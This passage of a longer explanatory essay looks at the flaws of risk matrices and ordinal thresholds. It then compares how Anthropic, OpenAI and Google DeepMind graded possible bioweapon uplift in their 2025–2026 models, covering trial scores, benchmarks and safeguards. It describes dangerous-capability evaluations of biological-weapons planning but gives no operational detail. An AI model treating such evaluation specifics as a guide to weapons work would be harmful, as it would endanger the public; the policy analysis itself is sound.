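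*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work that uses an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because each spill is larger. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

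The colours on the warehouse grid are certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is red and the other green. The smallest red risk is £400,000 (two-thirds of £600,000), and the largest green risk is £300,000. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of randomly chosen pairs have one red and one green hazard. According to Cox, a typical matrix can rank even fewer pairs correctly and unambiguously, less than 10%.

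The other 90% are not necessarily in the wrong order. If chance and loss are also uncorrelated on the warehouse grid, 43% of pairs share a colour, so the matrix does not rank them. It reverses only about 2% of the pairs with different colours. Under these conditions, the matrix mainly loses detail, and reversals like that of the roof and the flood are rare.

When severe hazards are rarer, a risk matrix often gives the smaller of two risks the higher grade. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix in which frequency and severity always have the same sum. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with cut-points at 0.5, and their sum is 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 is low on both axes, so it is graded low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.135. A hazard with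 severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is high on one axis, so it is graded medium, but its risk is only 0.065.

Along this line, every low-grade hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every medium-grade hazard has less. The matrix therefore puts every pair of one low-grade and one medium-grade hazard in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some hazards of this kind. Vatanpour and colleagues expect more serious hazards to be rarer in many real settings, because people have already worked to make them so.

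### Why better colouring does not solve the problem

Cox also worked out which colourings make sense, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through the proofs. The minimum requirement is that every red risk should be larger than every green one, so a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Two hazards just either side of such an edge have almost the same risk, and if the green one is slightly further up the edge than the red one, its risk is larger.

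The left column and the bottom row cannot contain red cells either, because those cells contain hazards whose severity or likelihood is almost zero. A matrix that meets the minimum requirement therefore needs at least three colours. Cox also required that a small rise in likelihood and severity should not take a hazard straight from green to red, and that hazards of equal risk should share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with three colours meets all these conditions, and the warehouse grid uses it.

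Even so, the matrix still ranks the roof and the flood in the wrong order. Hazards of equal risk lie on a sloping curve, because a smaller loss can offset a greater chance, but the edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal. A finer grid follows the curve more closely but never matches it. Many matrices do not even meet Cox's conditions. According to an SPE summary of a review of oil-industry papers, most of the papers did not assign colours consistently, and some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

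The wording of the bands causes further problems. Krisper describes the safety standard for car electronics, which combines severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control into a grade. Moving a borderline case from the strictest grade, D, to C can halve the cost of development. One exposure band covers situations that arise "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises six times a year does not clearly fit either band, and the engineers who choose between them may work for the company that would save money from a lower grade.

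### The defence of matrices

People who use risk matrices often have few reliable figures. A hospital manager may not be able to look up the chance that a new procedure will go wrong, but can ask staff to place it on a grid. If one nurse calls it likely and another unlikely, the manager can ask them why. Vatanpour and colleagues accept this use. They think organisations should keep matrices to inform decisions but should not decide by colour alone.

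*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) rejects the argument that scarce data justifies using a matrix, because a matrix still requires experts to judge likelihood and severity. It proposes that the same experts help build a quantitative model instead. For earthquake damage, geologists can estimate how often earthquakes occur and how strong they are, engineers can estimate the damage at each strength, and a simulation can combine these estimates into a range of costs. This works well for earthquakes because they have long records. For something that has never happened, the model's inputs may be guesses too, although building the model still requires people to write down each guess separately.

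Assessors may still disagree about a rating after discussing it. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and travel. They found that assessors could rate the same hazard very differently, even after long reflection. They attribute this to differences in beliefs and worldview that assessors seldom acknowledge. A meeting can reveal these differences, but the final report omits them because it gives each hazard a single colour.

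Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 on a logarithmic scale, so the conditions for reversals were present. The green category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand, which confirmed the loss of detail. But the real infections showed no reversal between colours, and the researchers found one only after adding invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The test is small, and the researchers chose the severity scores themselves, but it suggests the worst case is less common than the theory alone might imply.

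In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested whether matrices help people understand risks. In the first of two experiments, 1,426 members of the British public answered questions about flood risks. On the harder questions, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18, which was not significantly higher than the 7.2 averaged by people who read a short paragraph.

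In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the labels on the bands made a much larger difference. Each band represented a likelihood or impact five times that of the band before. People who saw the bands numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4, while those who saw 1 to 5 scored 7.6, even though the researchers had told both groups about the fivefold steps. This is Stevens's point about ordinal numerals, that a reader who sees 1 to 5 tends to assume equal steps. These experiments measured the public's understanding, so they don't show whether professionals make better decisions with a matrix.

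The same researchers, at Cambridge's Winton Centre, found that colour itself can distort choices. The centre reports that people favoured moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. It recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform.

### How often a second measurement changes the grade

The losses on the warehouse grid occur even if the owner knows every chance and cost exactly. Measurement error causes further mistakes. The simplest example is a normally distributed quantity with one cut-point at the median, so that half the cases are in each grade. Suppose somebody measures every case twice and the two sets of scores correlate at ρ.

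Rescale both sets of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second score can then be written as

second score = ρ × first score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is also normal and is independent of the first score. On a graph with the first score along one axis and the noise along the other, the cases form a round cloud with the same density in every direction. One straight line through the centre separates the grades on the first measurement and another separates them on the second. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). Cases that change grade lie in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. The rest keep their grade:

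probability of the same grade = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

When ρ is 0, the two measurements give the same grade half the time, as two coin tosses would. When ρ is 0.9, which is good for a test of ability, they give the same grade 85.6% of the time, so about 14% of cases change grade on a retest. A single test puts about 10% of cases in a different grade from the one their true scores would give.

Cases that first score within half a standard deviation of the line make up about 38% of all cases but account for 84% of the changes. A case that first scores exactly on the line has a 50% chance of falling on either side next time. The chance of a change drops to 15% at half a standard deviation from the line and 2% at one standard deviation.

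When the cut-point is far from the middle, fewer cases change grade overall, but a much larger share of the smaller group does. With the same correlation and a cut-point two standard deviations below the average, such as an IQ of 70, less than 2% of all cases change grade, but about 41% of those who score below the cut-point on the first test score above it on the second. A test can therefore seem very consistent across the whole population but give unstable results for the people it was meant to identify.

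More grades mean more edges, so more cases change grade. With four grades of equal size and a correlation of 0.9, about 35% of cases change on a retest, compared with 14% for two grades, but only about 2% move by more than one grade. Suppose the four grades lead to four equally spaced levels of treatment, and the two grades only to the lowest and highest. The average change in treatment is about 12% of the full range with four grades and 14% with two. Four grades hardly reduce the total change in treatment, but they replace a few large changes with many small ones. This is better if a large mistake does more than three times the harm of a mistake one-third its size.

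### When to use the stricter grade

The argument from inductive risk, that the costs of mistakes should affect a decision, can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the true value is above the line, C_over the cost of being strict when there was no need, and C_under the cost of being lenient when strictness was necessary. The stricter grade is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the more lenient grade is a mistake with probability *p*. The expected costs are:

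stricter grade: (1 − *p*) × C_over

more lenient grade: *p* × C_under

The stricter grade has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_over is less than *p* × C_under, which means when

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If needless leniency is nine times as bad as needless strictness, the stricter grade is better whenever *p* is above 10%. Weather services already use rules of this form. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of a service that warns of damaging wind if the chance of a gust over 90 kilometres an hour is at least 10%. On this reasoning, such a service treats a missed storm as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

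The formula also applies to the dispute in *Hall v. Florida*. Alito's more-likely-than-not standard corresponds to *p* = 50%, so it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Given Hall's score, the chance that his true score was within the limit was between 23% and 38%. If refusing to hear a disabled defendant's evidence is nine times as bad as holding an unnecessary hearing, a court should hear the evidence whenever that chance is above 10%, so it should have heard Hall's.

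The rule still leaves a cutoff, but at a lower score. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the standard error of measurement is 4 points. If measurement error is the only source of uncertainty, the chance of a true score above 70 is 10% at an observed score of about 64.9, which is 1.28 standard errors below the threshold. A case that scores 65.0 therefore gets the stricter grade and a case that scores 64.8 gets the more lenient one, although the difference between them is much smaller than the measurement error.

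But putting a case on the wrong side matters much less at the new line than at the old one. At the new line, where *p* is 10%, both grades have an expected loss of 0.9 (0.9 × 1 for the stricter grade and 0.1 × 9 for the more lenient one). At the old line, where *p* is 50%, the more lenient grade has an expected loss of 4.5 and the stricter one only 0.5. A small measurement error near 70 could therefore lead to a much worse decision under the old rule, while a small error near 64.9 hardly changes the expected loss under the new one.

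People who disagree strongly about how bad each kind of mistake is may still agree roughly on where to act. If needless leniency is 999 times as bad as needless strictness, instead of 9 times, the stricter grade is better whenever *p* is above 0.1%, and the line falls at about 57.6. Making the worse mistake more than a hundred times worse therefore moves the line by about seven points. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed even in rare cases, which few tests have enough data to show. The rule also assumes that all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad, so it is less suitable where being slightly above the line is harmless but being far above it is disastrous.

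### Margins, intervals, separate scores and small steps

**A margin below the line** is the simplest way to apply this rule, and some AI companies use one, but it gives more cases the stricter grade unnecessarily. In the example with a median split and a correlation of 0.9, a single test wrongly gives 5.1% of all cases the more lenient grade and 5.1% the stricter one. A margin of 1.28 standard errors cuts the wrongly lenient grades to 0.6% but raises the wrongly strict ones to about 16%. If a wrongly lenient grade has a weight of 9 and a wrongly strict one a weight of 1, the average weighted error per case falls from 0.51 to 0.22. If both have a weight of 1, it rises from 0.10 to 0.17. A margin is therefore worth having only if one mistake is clearly worse than the other, and its width should depend on how much worse.

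Reporting the score with its interval preserves information that the grade discards. A reader who sees "66, with a 95% range of 58 to 74" knows that a second test could be useful, and can weigh the consequences of an error differently from the tester. An interval can also show uncertainty on both axes of a matrix. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, had healthcare professionals rate the same scenarios on a standard matrix and with a method that shows each rating as a two-dimensional interval. But somebody must still set a rule for intervals that cross a line between grades, because without one an official can cite whichever end of the interval supports the decision they prefer.

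**Separate scores for separate abilities**, such as the OECD's, keep differences visible, but readers can miss that several modest scores add up to a serious total. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts on a matrix that issues a yellow warning when any one of three categories (moderate, severe or extreme rain) reaches a 10% chance. The first forecast gives each category a 9% chance, so it triggers no warning, even though the total chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. The second gives moderate rain an 11% chance and the other two categories no chance, and it triggers a yellow warning.

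Their solution is to make the categories overlap. Forecasters estimate the chance of moderate rain *or worse*, then of severe rain or worse, then of extreme rain, and the service issues the highest warning that any of these estimates warrants. This works because the categories are degrees of the same thing. Separate abilities, such as writing computer code and planning an experiment, have no such order, so someone must consider whether they are dangerous in combination. Setting a separate threshold for each ability also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 41%.

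Responses that rise in small steps reduce the harm from being on the wrong side of any line. They also reduce the reward for arguing a borderline case into a lower grade, which is large when the difference between D and C is half the cost of developing a car system. Many safeguards can rise gradually, such as the number of people who check a product or how closely a company monitors its use. A margin or a rule based on costs is more useful for decisions that have no intermediate steps, such as whether a court passes a death sentence, or that can't be reversed, such as whether a company publishes a model's weights.

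### Thresholds based on estimated risk

All the remedies above take the original line as given, but some researchers want to derive it from the amount of harm people are willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that other industries already do this. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The hundredfold range between the two lines makes a small error in the estimate unlikely to move a plant from one label to the other.

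Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set capability thresholds indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how an AI system could lead to harm, and uses the model to find the capability level at which the risk would be too high. The company would still rely mainly on that threshold for day-to-day decisions, but it would have to say what the threshold is meant to achieve.

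Suppose a company accepts at most 0.001 additional successful attacks a year, and expects 20 people a year to try with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.001/20, or one in 20,000. If the number of people could be anywhere from two to 200, the maximum increase could be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in 200,000. The company's capability threshold is therefore uncertain by a factor of a hundred, even though its limit on risk is precise.

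*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks to handle this kind of uncertainty. A Bayesian network represents the steps that lead to harm as linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables before it. For phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords, the variables could include how convincing the messages are and how many the criminals can send. Test results and reports of real attacks then update the probabilities. Decision-makers can compare the resulting probability of harm with a limit, though experts may still have to estimate some of the probabilities using their own judgement.

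Some existing thresholds already contain numbers. According to the same paper, the AI company Magic sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. Another part of the threshold applies if an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This part gives exact figures for the time and money but not for the probability.

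Estimating risk well also requires knowing how people might misuse a system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A network that omits a route to harm will underestimate the risk, however carefully its builders fill in the rest. Koessler and colleagues say that a firm limit on risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, but the incentive remains if companies still estimate the risk themselves.

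## Biological-risk thresholds at three AI companies

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that might have been able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. None could establish whether its model had reached the company's own threshold, but all three adopted stricter safeguards anyway. Under the rule of choosing the grade with the least expected harm, this is the right choice when needless leniency is much worse than needless strictness. The companies defined and tested the dangerous ability differently and gave their findings different labels, so the labels alone don't show which model was the most dangerous.

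### How the companies word their thresholds

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or model card when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reserved the label High for a model that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) described a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, producing a "substantial increase" in that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

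| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ASL-3 | High | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
| Assumed user | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novice | Low-resourced actor |
| Help compared with | Tools of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Words with no stated size | "significantly" | "meaningfully", "severe" | "significantly", "substantial", "low-resourced" |

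All three comparisons stay fixed as AI improves.

The users assumed in these thresholds differ more than they seem to. Suppose a virologist with a doctorate works alone in a rented garage. She has few resources, so helping her might count toward Google DeepMind's threshold, but she knows far more than the people in Anthropic's definition. A wealthy group of engineering graduates fits Anthropic's definition but is not low-resourced. A model that helped only one of them could cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

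None of the definitions specifies the amount of help, or even whether to measure it as a ratio or a difference. A model that doubles a beginner's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million adds almost nothing to it, but doubling the chance from 10% to 20% is obviously dangerous.

### Changes to the ladders

Each company's threshold is part of a scale of labelled levels. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, originally described both models and safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since October 2024 they have described only sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds have determined which set a model needs. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped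 in discrete levels". A model may be close to a dangerous level in biology and far from one in another field, so it has no obvious place on a single scale.

OpenAI began in December 2023 with four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 it kept only High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. OpenAI could already release models rated Low or Medium, so the distinction between those levels had little effect on release decisions. But a model's rise from Low to Medium gave outsiders some warning that models were approaching High, and the two-level system doesn't provide this.

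Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and then defines the abilities a model would need for them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for regular "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below each level, which a model should reach before the level itself.

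### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy in 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. Most of the tests were therefore "rule-out" tests, on which a poor score shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has the ability, are harder to run and usually involve people.

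In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported such a trial by July 2025.

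The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. The ratio between them, which Anthropic calls uplift, was 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was only just within the acceptable range, since a control average of 22.5% would have raised the ratio to the 2.8 limit. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although every participant's plan contained critical failures.

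The upper cut-point could not have been reached. *Claude 4 You* noted that five times the control score of 25% is 125%. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if this means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible difference was 75 points. The post includes a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, that the company uses several measures and knows this one is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". So the trial could have shown that a model was safe enough, but not, by either measure, that one was clearly dangerous.

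Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time. Here are both models' results on four of the tests.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-points | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
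| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The tests gave conflicting results. On the first virology task, which Opus 4 did without human help, it scored above the line taken to show that a model had reached the threshold. On the weapons questions it scored far below the line and slightly worse than two older Claude models, though Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable. On a multiple-choice virology test, even the previous model had beaten the average expert, so the test could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

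Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, and Anthropic's own rule for that zone was to test further. The company still kept it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, because it had done much worse than Opus 4 in the planning trial and had not worried the outside experts. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and Anthropic published no rule for combining conflicting results. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4, and the question cannot be answered from the published scores.

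Anthropic also relied on expert impressions. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models, a method called red-teaming. This test had no fixed cut-point. The specialists reported on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

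Because of the ASL-3 label, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The company called the decision provisional and said it might relax the safeguards if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

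### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could browse the web, run code and use other services for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry but acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

OpenAI's main reason was that several small improvements could together take a model over the High threshold. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of it. If a company reacts only when a model scores ten points higher on some test than the previous one, and each new model gains four, five releases add 20 points without a reaction.

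The agent was hard to place from its test scores. It beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but so did much older models. On questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down, it scored higher than 80% of experts with doctorates, but not higher than the answers the experts agreed on. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but below the median expert's 42%.

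That last comparison was sensitive to small changes in method. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for its previous model, o3, one point above the median expert. The company then improved the measurement by doing more to exclude answers that models could have looked up, and o3's score fell below the median expert's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent by hand. On ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also failed on fifteen hard virology questions that o3 usually failed. In two further tests, the agent scored lower than o3, but its behaviour seemed to have changed: it answered after about 15 seconds, without its usual long series of steps. The results suggest that the agent was better at research than o3, but the question sets were too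 small and selective to show how much closer it was to High.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. But they thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that beginners would still need practical skills and good judgement. The model's mistakes could also set back a semi-experienced person by months. The experts' evidence that the model helps was therefore strongest for people more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition.

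*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, by a researcher who tracks dangerous-capability tests, notes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, yet only the agent was graded as possibly High. It also says that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. The company had previously been able to argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but now it had to show that its safeguards worked.

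According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, the High label led the company to train the model to refuse requests that could serve harmful purposes, run classifiers at all times, monitor the model's reasoning and set up procedures to act against users who broke the rules. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, again without definitive evidence.

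### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind published its findings on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. It ran a full set of tests because the model was exceptionally different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. The new model did better than its predecessors on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test the company reported, but the company regards the knowledge in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. The model's longer answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but it did not consistently get through every difficult step.

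Expert red-teaming counted for more. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside worked through scenarios in which someone with few resources attempts an attack. They then estimated how much the model would increase the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but thought the model gave substantial help in some parts of the process compared with web searches.

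Such estimates are difficult to combine when experts disagree about the starting point. If one expert thinks a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and another thinks it raises it from 10% to 12%, both see a rise of two percentage points. But the first thinks the model triples the chance, while the second thinks the chance grows by only a fifth. Google DeepMind published neither the experts' figures nor the value of its alert threshold, saying that details of its threat models could assist misuse. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the grade.

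Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for biological and other CBRN weapons, and that the company needed more tests to determine whether the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level. It released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, automated and human reviews of its use, and penalties for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the argument that these measures were enough. The security of the model's weights already met the standard for the higher level, so the uncertainty did not affect how the company needed to protect them.

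The alert threshold worked as a safety margin, because Google DeepMind acted before it knew whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. But this meant that the alert threshold determined when safeguards were applied, and it has borderline cases of its own. The finding was that the model had "enough technical knowledge" in certain scenarios, and an outsider cannot tell how much is enough.

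All three companies knew much the same thing, that their models might have crossed the line and needed further tests. Yet OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent High, Google DeepMind reported an early warning, and Anthropic's label referred to the safeguards and left the model's ability undecided. A reader comparing only the labels might think ChatGPT agent was the most dangerous. The scores don't show which model was most dangerous either, because the companies used different versions of SecureBio's virology questions. Anthropic required a model to select every correct answer and no wrong ones, and the average expert scored 22.1%. Google DeepMind used a single-choice version, and the human average on OpenAI's version was 40%.

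### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then, its models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high.

Anthropic had looked for stronger evidence by supporting an "extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do practical work in a laboratory. Its announcement did not name the trial. The same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest published trial of this kind, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. This may not be the trial Anthropic meant, but it shows why such evidence can remain ambiguous.

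The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their answers. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

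Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The difference could easily have arisen by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

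Other results favoured AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for completing all three central tasks was 1.32 times, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

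The top of each range is below 2.8, the figure Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. But Anthropic's figure compares marks for written plans, while these estimates compare the shares of people who completed practical work, so the ranges do not establish that the AI models of mid-2025 helped beginners too little to cause concern. The trial also did not settle what "significantly" means.

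The participants' experience helps to explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's organisers, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and beginners struggled to get accurate help. Benchmarks don't test whether beginners can work out what to ask, because they give the model a clear question.

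The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic had complained about this kind of delay. A null result for an older model is weak evidence about a newer one, especially if users are also getting better at getting help from AI.

Anthropic responded to its uncertainty by adopting safeguards, but it thought the same uncertainty had weakened its case for action by others. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to respond. A company may have good reason to protect its own product against a risk it can't rule out, but that reason is less likely to persuade a government to restrict a whole industry.

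### CB-1 and CB-2

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and largely repeats the 2025 threshold. It still applies when a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but the written policy now adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and applies when a model can "functionally substitute" for rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

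Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model". The policy in force from July is less vague than most because it gives examples. A team seeking such a weapon might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the relevant experts might number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the definition gives no probability of success, so it is unclear whether a model that let one such team in ten succeed would meet the threshold.

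In 2025, Anthropic's next threshold above ASL-3 covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes, for example by greatly accelerating work already under way. A model that made a team's existing experts much faster could have met that definition, but might not meet one that requires the model to replace a missing expert.

This difference mattered for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding nearly meets the 2025 threshold but does not meet the new one. The newer definition may describe the most serious danger better, since Anthropic was trying to identify the point at which scarce expertise stops being an obstacle, but the same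 ability could receive a lower grade under it.

In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its latest model had CB-1 abilities, and was more definite about this than it had been about Opus 4. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain biological tasks. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and only vetted users have direct access to it.

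*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2 but found the evidence thin. Most of it came from experts' judgements of the model's advice and ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated biology task, the reviewers estimated that the people Anthropic compared with the model had two to ten times its resources, so the model's score may have been too low. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks.

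A company that relies on three people's opinions cannot tell how often a different three would disagree, which matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. A small panel can still be right, as Tredgold sometimes was when he corrected a teacher's report.

### Discretion and precaution

Critics object that a developer can choose its model's grade if it writes a vague threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic's current policy requires a strong argument that a model is safe instead of listing particular tests and controls, an approach the company had found too rigid. Anthropic partly concedes the critics' point, acknowledging that its policy leaves flexibility and that one company's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the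 arguments are adequate.

More specific definitions help outsiders only if the company is willing to apply them when the result is inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted that the definitions in Anthropic's August 2026 report were more specific than before, but thought that Anthropic, in the report, had accepted versions of several objections without changing its conclusions.

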